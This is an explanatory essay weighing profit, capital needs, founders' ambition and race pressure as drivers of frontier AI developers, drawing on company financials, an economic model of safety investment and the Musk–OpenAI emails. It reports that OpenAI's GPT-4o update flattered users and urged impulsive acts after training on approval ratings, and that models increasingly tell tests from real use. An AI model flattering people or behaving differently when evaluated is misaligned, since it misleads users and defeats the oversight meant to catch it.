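# What drives frontier AI developers: profit, personal ambition and institutional pressure, and whether a different setting would change the outcome

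## The question and how it can be tested

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Only a handful exist. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to much larger companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising. SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk started as xAI, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. The Chinese company DeepSeek is not one of Epoch AI's five, but its R1 model briefly matched the leading American models in early 2025, according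 to Quartz.

Observers disagree about why frontier AI developers build their systems as fast as they do. Some point to profit, others to the ambitions of founders and the careers of staff. Still others think competition would force almost anyone in those positions to act the same way. The answer affects which changes would work. Replacing the leaders would change the pace if the wishes of a few founders set it. But if competition sets the pace, new leaders would soon behave like the old ones, and only a rule that binds all the competitors would slow them down.

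Companies now do nearly all of this work. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry and one to academia. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so the figure doesn't cover every model. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) attributes the shift away from universities to the data, computing power and talent that the research now requires.

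Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model cost about $490 million, based on roughly 246 million hours of chip use at a rental price of about $2 an hour. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs of released models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

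### Three questions in one

The question of why developers behave as they do includes at least three narrower ones: what the people involved want, whether those wants change what their organisation does, and whether the same work would go differently in another kind of institution.

Knowing what motivates AI developers may not tell us what determines their companies' decisions, or whether a different setting would change the outcome. Two chief executives may release their models in the same week because each is watching the other, even if one cares only about money and the other doesn't care about it at all. A founder's ambition may explain why a company exists but have no effect on its release schedule ten years later. Proof that profit drives today's companies would not show that a university or a government ministry would be more careful, since both have rivalries of their own.

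Much of the public argument confuses these questions with one another. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It finds that all three profess very similar aims of benefiting humanity, and argues that all three favour financial interest when the two conflict. Lévesque's explanation is that AI is expensive and companies must keep raising funds. A laboratory whose staff were indifferent to wealth would have the same costs, so the argument, if correct, is little evidence of whether anyone at these companies had good intentions to begin with. It is much better evidence of whether such intentions survive there.

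### The candidate explanations

The profit motive is the aim of earning a financial return for owners. Owners here include founders, outside investors and staff who hold shares, so an engineer paid partly in equity (shares or rights to them) has a profit motive in the same sense as a venture capitalist.

The need for capital is an organisation's dependence on outside money to keep operating, and it can exist without any wish for profit. Anthropic's accounts show why the two should be distinguished. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and at the end of June held more cash than all but two companies outside banking. It has also committed itself to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, which it can recoup only if its annual revenue grows to a similar size. Managers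 in that position have to sell, whatever they privately care about, but they also signed the commitments. A developer content to stay smaller would need less money, so the need for capital doesn't explain why an organisation chose to work on that scale.

Personal ambition is the wish for achievement, recognition, power or a place in history, rather than money. Companies can satisfy it as well as universities can. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work that, as Chesterman and Loy stress, a corporate laboratory conceived and funded. Power can also come separately from money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, a single special share with no economic rights will give an entity run by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.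 The founders evidently value control, but this arrangement is not enough to establish why. They might want influence for its own sake, or they might want to protect their other shareholdings or the company's stated purpose.

That last possibility is an instance of mission belief, the sincere belief that one's own organisation should build the technology because the world will be better for it. Mission belief goes further than thinking that advanced AI will do enormous good, because it includes the conviction that it matters who builds it. A person without that conviction could be happy for somebody else to build it.

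All of these except the need for capital are facts about people. Institutional pressure acts on whoever holds a position, and comes from sources such as competitors, investors, customers and superiors. The need for capital is one of its main sources, because it gives investors power over developers. Race pressure is the part of institutional pressure that comes from fear of being overtaken by a rival. The common view that shareholders are the chief source of pressure may be too narrow. A chapter on AI companies in the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that for privately held developers the greater threat to the mission may come from other groups in the American technology world. If so, a company could reduce its shareholders' power and remain under almost as much pressure as before.

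Finally, the setting is the kind of institution that does the work: a company, nonprofit, university or government body. The setting determines who owns the results, and it also shapes how people work. Chesterman and Loy trace the authority of universities to shared practices such as peer review, openness about methods and professional independence, and a company can adopt or drop these as it likes. Changing a company's legal form, for example to a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests), is a smaller change than moving from one setting to another.

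In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a model in March, its safety testers ask for time until June, and the company releases it in April. It would be hard to tell from outside whether profit, personal ambition or institutional pressure drove that decision.

| Explanation | Why April | What would have made the company wait |
|---|---|---|
| Profit motive | Two more months of sales, and a higher value for the owners' shares | A later date that earned the owners more |
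| Need for capital | Payments for chips fall due, and lenders want to see revenue | Enough money in hand to cover the bills |
| Personal ambition | The chief executive wants to be first | Credit for the achievement without a launch |
| Mission belief | Leaders think the model will do good, and that a careful developer should lead the field | Evidence that early release would do more harm than good |
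| Race pressure | A rival plans to launch in May | A rival that also agreed to wait |

The release date is consistent with every explanation in the table. Only the right-hand column distinguishes them, and it describes events that did not happen. In a real company, several explanations will usually be true together, because a rival's launch threatens revenue, share value and glory at once.

Anthropic's filing is a real example of the same difficulty. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will take its other proposed steps to slow development only if the whole industry does. According to his summary in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the filing also claims that Anthropic will lose to rivals unless it reaches the point where AI systems improve AI systems. One would expect this from a developer under race pressure,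 but a developer that simply wanted to make money could have written it too, because being overtaken would lose it money.

### What there is to explain

Four outcomes are specific enough to test: what a developer builds, how soon it releases the result, how much it tests the result before release, and what it publishes. "Behaviour" on its own is too vague. Outsiders can measure some of these outcomes much better than others.

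A developer's model releases show what it builds, and its division of computing power gives a rougher indication. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Developers publish release dates but usually not the time between finishing a model and releasing it, which would show whether they rushed.

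Testing is the hardest of the four. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, though most such measures remain voluntary. It also found that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Two developers could therefore each spend six weeks on tests and learn very different amounts. Outsiders also cannot easily compare the results, because developers rarely disclose safety results on a common set of benchmarks, according to AI News's report on the Stanford survey.

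Publication is easier to count, and it is declining. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made the code open source for only four, according to Stanford HAI. A commentary from Fudan University reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40. This decline has several possible causes, because secrecy protects revenue, preserves a lead over rivals, and can keep dangerous methods away from people who would misuse them.

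### Two comparisons

Since a single decision fits so many explanations, evidence has to come from comparing decisions. Two kinds of comparison could settle something.

One test follows the same people under different pressures. If a researcher publishes freely at a university and stops on joining a company, or if a management team shortens its testing whenever a rival announces a launch, then the pressure caused the change, because the people are the same. OpenAI's history offers a rough example. Its charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shares its values, in order to avoid a race late in the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). In December 2024 the company proposed to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent, and its leaders described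 the change as necessary to secure more investment (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Sam Altman was among the leaders both when the charter was written and when the change was proposed. But many of his colleagues had left in between and the technology had changed greatly, so the case is suggestive at best. Most comparisons over time have this problem. People also choose their moves, so a researcher who leaves a university for a company may already have lost interest in publishing.

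The other comparison looks at different people under the same pressure. The leading American developers have founders with different histories and professed beliefs, but they sell to mostly the same customers. If they still release models at the same pace and test them equally thoroughly, the differences between the people cannot have much effect. Lévesque's study makes this comparison and finds convergence.

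Convergence in behaviour has two possible causes. Pressure may change how everyone under it behaves, or selection may remove people and organisations unwilling to compete, as they leave, are replaced or fall behind. If selection is the cause, the leaders we can observe resemble each other because the others have gone, and we cannot infer that a randomly chosen person in the same position would act as they do. Distinguishing between the two causes requires information about those who left or never joined, which is scarcer than information about those who stayed.

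The leading developers also face slightly different pressures, which helps to test what drives them. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, while Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous stocks of chips. All four face much the same rivals, but they depend on outside money to different degrees. If Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory rush as much as the others, the need for capital cannot be the main reason developers rush.

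Both comparisons are among companies, so neither can show what would happen in a different setting. Industry produced 87 notable models in 2025 and academia produced one, which leaves hardly any frontier developers outside industry to compare with. The evidence has to come from nonprofits that later changed, other sciences and past government projects, and each of these cases differs from present-day AI in more than its setting.

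### Evidence about motives

The comparisons concern conduct. AI industry leaders talk constantly about their reasons, but their statements are weak evidence of what they want, because the speaker nearly always gains from being believed. When Anthropic and OpenAI warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, raised the question "What do they have to gain?" A warning could plausibly advertise the power of the product or build support for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. It could also be sincere, and a sincere warning would read the same. Three companies also profess nearly the same purpose in their mission statements, so those statements cannot explain any difference between them.

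A securities filing is better evidence about facts because the law penalises false statements in it, but it is less reliable about motives because it is still written for investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic claims a great mission in its filing while also trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Choices that cost people money deserve the most weight as evidence of motive. Someone who gives up a fortune in shares to resign, or a company that holds back a finished product while a rival sells one, has shown that something mattered more than the money. The loss must matter to the person who bears it, so a billionaire who declines a salary has shown almost nothing. Even a costly choice doesn't show why someone made it. An employee who resigns may be acting on conscience, or may have quarrelled with a superior or received a better offer.

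Private records rank next as evidence, and they can show why developers acted as they did. People writing to colleagues or in a diary have less reason to perform for the public, which is why the founders' emails that emerged in litigation over OpenAI have attracted so much attention. The emails are still not neutral, because founders often write to persuade each other and the lawyers on each side pick the passages that serve their client.

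Views that a person held before there was anything to gain rank third. Someone who argued for the importance of AGI when the subject brought neither money nor status cannot have invented the belief to justify later wealth. Such a record shows the person's motive at the start, but fifteen years of success may have added others. Public statements rank last, except those that damage the speaker's own interests.

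Even well-established sincerity is limited evidence of what drives developers, because people easily believe what they profit from believing. Decisions are more informative when the motives would lead to different choices. If investors' interests, the mission and fear of rivals are all reasons to build a larger model, an observer cannot learn from the decision to build it which motive prevailed. An observer can learn much more when a developer turns down revenue for the sake of the mission, or abandons a safety commitment that was costing it money.

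## Profit and the need for capital

The argument that profit drives frontier AI developers has three premises: frontier models are very expensive, investors expect a return, and a developer can deliver that return only by selling products and holding a large share of the market. The conclusion is that developers put products and speed ahead of caution whenever they conflict. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) makes a version of this argument. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and must keep producing better models to justify them. It adds that Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years, and that developers can profit from that investment only by outpacing their competitors.

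The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because caution costs a developer money only if customers, insurers and courts fail to reward it. Where they do reward it, even a company that cared only about profit would test its models thoroughly. The argument therefore depends heavily on who pays when a model does harm.

### What frontier models cost, and who pays

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its securities filing on November 2, 2026. Its revenue rose to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It also made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic blames the loss mainly on computing power bought under expensive short-term contracts. It also cites $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to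 charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit.

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so its figures come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. This excludes another $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's adjusted figure also excludes pay in shares, along with the charitable charges, so the two figures are roughly comparable.

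| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result as a share of revenue | +15% | −109% |
| The same share one quarter earlier | +19% | −150% |

OpenAI needs outside money to keep operating at its present size, while Anthropic currently needs very little. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed, which suggests that customers have paid for most of its spending so far.

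Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments. Only $70 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It can therefore pay next year's bills without hurrying a product out, but it cannot pay the later ones unless its sales keep growing.

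Frontier AI is expensive to develop, but developers chose the scale. Bengio and colleagues describe the industry's data centre plans as a bet that computing power will remain important to progress. The prospect of enormous profit is one reason to make such a bet, and if that was the developers' reason, their wish for profit created the need for capital.

### What investors expect

Investors expect a return, but it is less clear how they can enforce that expectation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its founders will hold a majority of votes on most matters, so outside shareholders will be unable to vote the founders out. They can instead put pressure on the company by refusing to buy the next issue of shares, or by paying less for it.

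Investors pay attention to who controls the company. Before the filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5. Open questions included whether the founders would keep control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake that elects most of the board, would keep its status. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down how much it would sacrifice for safety in the filing. If so, its managers presumably expected investors to dislike such sacrifices.

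Investors can also be patient. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. OpenAI had still completed an $11 billion funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation by mid-November, according to *OpenAI 單季營收衝上百億美元 營業虧損擴大至 109 億* (商傳媒, 2026).

### How a company can lose money and still pursue profit

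OpenAI's losses are consistent with seeking profit, because owners care about what a company will earn in future. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion more than it takes in this year, and the resulting model gives it a one-in-five chance of a business worth $200 billion. That chance is worth $40 billion on average, four times the loss. Owners who wanted only money, and could afford the risk, would approve the spending even though they would probably lose the money.

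Owners and employees who hold equity do not have to wait for the profits, because they can sell their shares to someone who expects those profits. OpenAI's valuation is about 25 times its annualised revenue, which makes sense only to a buyer who expects much larger sales. Much of Anthropic's reported loss reflects its investors' gains. Of the $104 billion net loss it reported for the first nine months of 2026, AP attributes $94 billion to an accounting adjustment for its financing agreements. Nolan links the similar charge in the third quarter to the rising value of the company's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

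Expected future value can justify almost any spending, so a developer's financial accounts alone can hardly disprove a profit motive. Its decisions about particular sources of revenue are more informative.

Sam Altman had called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort", but OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year. Financial pressure very plausibly explains the reversal, and a change of leader cannot, because Altman was chief executive throughout. Yet $1 billion is only about 2% of a year's losses at the third-quarter rate, so the advertising is easier to understand as an attempt to build a large business for later than as a way to meet OpenAI's current need for capital.

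Anthropic's dispute with the American military is evidence in the other direction. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Its managers gave up revenue and accepted the risk of losing more, which a company intent on short-term profit would have avoided. The refusal might still be profitable in the long run if it attracts staff and customers who share the company's objections.

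### Market share, products and caution

Returns depend on having a competitive product, and a developer that falls behind can lose business within months. Mowshowitz connects Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter with several models that users disliked and with the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic also lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to lower prices and negotiated discounts. If customers switch so easily, a lead brings in money only while it lasts, and developers have to keep releasing better models to keep the revenue they have.

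The need for capital doesn't always override caution. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them moving in opposite directions. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. It warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. After customers complained about refusals, Anthropic released models that intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions. Some users would also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

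OpenAI was the more cautious of the two even though it was losing far more money, which suggests that the need for capital does not decide such matters, but one pair of decisions cannot settle the point. Anthropic may have made its filters more accurate, which would have helped its customers without making anyone less safe. OpenAI's restrictions may also have had a commercial purpose, because a developer will find it harder to sell shares if its model helps criminals break into a bank. Axios describes both companies as trying to reassure investors and regulators at once.

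### Harms that fall on outsiders

The strongest economic reason to expect a profit-seeking company to be too incautious is that it doesn't pay for all the harm it does. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Air pollution is the usual example, because a factory and its customers can agree on a price that ignores the harm its smoke does to the neighbours.

Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on extra tests that would prevent, on average, $200 million of harm. If $30 million of that harm would reach the company through lost sales and legal claims, and the rest would fall on strangers, the company would lose an average of $20 million by running the tests, even though society as a whole would gain $150 million. A manager could skip them without being greedy, because one who only needs to keep the company solvent faces the same loss. A manager who had money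 to spare and cared about the strangers could still decide to pay.

Securities law reflects the same division, because a prospectus exists to protect the people who buy the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for AI. Anthropic does tell investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but in a prospectus even these count as risks to the value of the shares.

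Safety research has the opposite problem, because its benefits also go to others. If one developer pays to discover a better way of testing models and publishes it, its rivals can use the method for free. A company that counts only its own gains will do less of this research than would be best for the industry as a whole.

### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much a chain of profit-seeking companies would invest in safety. One upstream provider sells access to a language model to several downstream firms, which compete for customers and use the model to cut their costs. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, rather than the provider, suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine.

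The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for itself.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets prices.

Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later stages, so Tsoy solves the game from the last stage backwards. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

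c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider trains on, and k is the amount the firm adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b measures how expensive accidents are. The exponent β determines how fast accidents decline as data accumulates. The exponent ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the provider's data less useful than the firm's own, because general training never quite fits a travel agency's business.

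Each firm adds data until the next item would cost more than it saves. That gives the firm a target for total safety,

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of an item of data and A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs. The firm then supplies whatever part of the target the provider has left undone. More spending by the provider therefore lets the firms spend less, but never lowers the total.

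The provider gains from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model, and the firms keep part of the benefit when they bargain. If it charges a flat subscription and has a share φ of the bargaining power, it collects a fraction φ of what its safety work is worth to the firms but bears the whole cost. As long as the firms still do some safety work themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximise the profits of the whole industry. With equal bargaining power and ρ at one half, that is a quarter. The firms would all gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has invested. Underinvestment is less certain when the provider does all the safety work, because other effects in the economic model favour more investment.

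The downstream firms tend to err in the opposite direction, spending more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes customers from its rivals. Each agency is willing to spend on safety to win those customers, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when a customer switches agencies. If β is 1 and the firms' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas put total safety about 15% above the industry's optimum with two firms and about 50% above it with five.

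More competition can still reduce safety, because each additional competitor reduces the others' sales, and a firm with fewer sales has less to gain from preventing accidents. In Tsoy's model, extra competitors lower total safety until the provider has so many customers that its own investment outweighs this effect. The level of safety that maximizes the industry's profits is also a low standard. It leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so safety above that level may still be too low for the public.

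Frontier developers are mostly upstream in the supply chain, where Tsoy finds that underinvestment in safety can occur even though someone in the chain pays for accidents. Harms to outsiders would make the underinvestment worse. The model has a single provider, so it cannot represent a race between developers. It also covers only smaller errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, not catastrophes.

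### The GPT-4o update

A case from 2025 shows how a measure of customer satisfaction can shape a model's behaviour. On April 25 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

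According to that account, the developers had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A reward signal is a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

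Before the update's release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, and it launched the update based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such qualitative concerns, even when test results are good.

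OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it overrode its testers, so that part of its account is credible. The case shows that user approval ratings can outweigh expert judgement in a decision to release a model. It doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a flattering model, or chose to use the ratings to raise revenue. Approval ratings don't measure sales, and a nonprofit that wanted to make a helpful assistant could easily have used them too. The quick withdrawal is just as ambiguous, because embarrassment hurts a business and also bothers people who care about their work.

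### Customers, insurers and courts

Optimists about the market reply that unsafe products are bad for business. Mills reports that many people, including President Trump, see the threat of civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe AI. This argument is convincing for harms that customers suffer and notice. For example, a business whose chatbot invents refund policies will complain to its supplier, demand a discount or switch to another. In Tsoy's model, larger fines for accidents increase spending on safety.

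Customers guard much less reliably against harms that they enjoy, fail to notice or pass on to others. GPT-4o's first users liked being flattered. The customers who complained to Anthropic about refusals wanted fewer interruptions to their work and had little reason to consider the rare user who might use a more permissive model to harm someone else.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) similarly distinguishes accidents that injure a product's buyers from accidents that injure third parties. Trout finds that market forces reinforce the law for small risks and injuries to buyers, but are insufficient for catastrophes that harm third parties. The law is also limited in these cases, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns. If an AI system caused $2 trillion of damage, Anthropic's $146.6 billion of liquidity would cover about 7% of it. Shareholders would lose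 only their investment, so they have no financial reason to care whether the damage is $2 trillion or $10 trillion. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay such damages judgment-proof. The prospect of a government rescue would further weaken the incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

Insurers could supply some of the missing discipline, because they would have to pay for accidents and so have reason to prevent them. They can inspect a developer, charge it more for risky conduct or refuse to cover it. But insurance also makes the developer less careful, since someone else will pay, and the net effect can go either way. The largest losses may be uninsurable. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

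Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, believes that insurers could do the most good by covering the catastrophes that standard policies exclude. This would take a specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally one that the developers own jointly. Trout doubts that such an insurer will appear unless the law requires developers to buy this cover.

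## Founders' ambition and belief in their mission

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an unusual amount of its founders' private writing, including emails from 2015 onwards and passages from a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Musk gave the organisation about $38 million in its early years and resigned as its co-chair in 2018. He later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charitable purpose of his gifts and enriching themselves. The emails and journal show the founders arguing about money, control and the fate of humanity when OpenAI had a few dozen employees and no product to sell.

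Musk and OpenAI have both quoted the record selectively. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted in September 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's reply, *The truth Elon left out* (2026), prints fuller call notes, in which Musk uses almost those words while asking how to turn the nonprofit into a company. The reply also prints long passages from Brockman's journal for November 2017, but omits a question he wrote in September about becoming a billionaire.

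The court never decided whose account of the motives was right, because a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had filed his suit too late. The jury reached that finding on May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). About a week earlier, she had said that the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports.

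### Altman's emails of 2015

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he then ran. Under his plan, a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn as much as people at a successful startup.

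Even if nobody can stop AI, founding another laboratory helps only if the extra competitor does not make everyone hurry. Altman did not address this in his argument, though he did promise that the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

In June he proposed a board of five to decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases, made up of Musk, Bill Gates, two other technology billionaires and himself. He thought whoever ran the team should probably not sit on it. The researchers would receive a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator, so their "significant financial upside" would be "uncorrelated to what they build". The value of those shares depended on many unrelated startups, so a researcher who held back a dangerous system would lose very little. Musk replied, "Agree on all". By February 2016, according to an email from Brockman, the founding staff were earning $275,000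 a year plus 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock.

These emails are good evidence that Altman took the danger seriously before he had a company to protect, and that he understood how equity could distort a researcher's judgement. They do not count against personal ambition, because the plan would have made him one of five people in control of a technology he expected to be enormously powerful. He also wanted Musk's money. Musk told Brockman a few months later that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress", so a warning about Google was probably the argument most likely to persuade him.

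### The dispute over control

By mid-2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need far more computing power than they had planned. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, told Musk in July that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Anthropic now spends about that much on computing and infrastructure every three months. The founders began discussing a for-profit company, then arguing about who would run it.

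OpenAI (2024) has published many of the messages that followed. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares and the post of chief executive. In a mid-September email he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected his influence to fall quickly to about a quarter as the board grew to sixteen. OpenAI also says that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. The claim about his children comes from the company he was suing, so it deserves less weight than his own email.

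Brockman and Sutskever objected on September 20 in an email to Musk and Altman. They wrote that Musk had told them he did not want to control AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that "absolute control is extremely important to you". He had insisted on being chief executive while telling them he hated the job. They feared he would keep his power as the company approached AGI, and reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". All of them already feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one.

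They questioned Altman too, writing that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was "truly" his "primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a report that Altman made a secret deal with the two men, under which he would get the title but resign in certain circumstances. But in the same email, they credited Altman with having "stood his ground" on the long-term control of AGI while they were ready to ignore it. That supports his 2026 testimony that he had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good their intentions.

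Finally, they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. The admission deserves more weight than most of what the founders wrote, because it made them look worse to the two people whose trust they needed.

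### Brockman's billion

Brockman's journal shows the same concern with money. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Lichtenberg (2026), in *'He wanted to be CEO'*, dates the entry to September 2017, relying on Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 order sending the case to trial. In a longer version on the website 3dtested, Brockman reasons that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

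In May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In 2015 Altman had planned to separate the researchers' fortunes from what they built. Brockman now loses about $300 million for every 1% fall in OpenAI's value, so he has a large personal interest in any decision that affects its sales.

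The journal entry proves that Brockman wanted money and was thinking about it while he decided whether to break with Musk. It does not prove that he would have accepted Musk's terms if he had not wanted money, because he also objected to one-man control. The November entries are more useful because in them he ranks options that the two motives would order differently. By then Musk was proposing to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, which could have given it a billion-dollar budget. Brockman's first choice was a "b-corp", the founders' name for a public benefit corporation, with a suitable control structure. His second was a well-funded nonprofit, and his third was to quit and start something new. He wrote, "We prefer the non-profit to tesla."

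Tesla could have paid him in valuable shares, so if he had cared only about money, he would probably have ranked it above a charity. Independence evidently mattered to him as well, whether for its own sake or for the mission's. He was not choosing under an immediate need for capital either. He estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make it move faster, although he and Sutskever expected to need $10 billion eventually.

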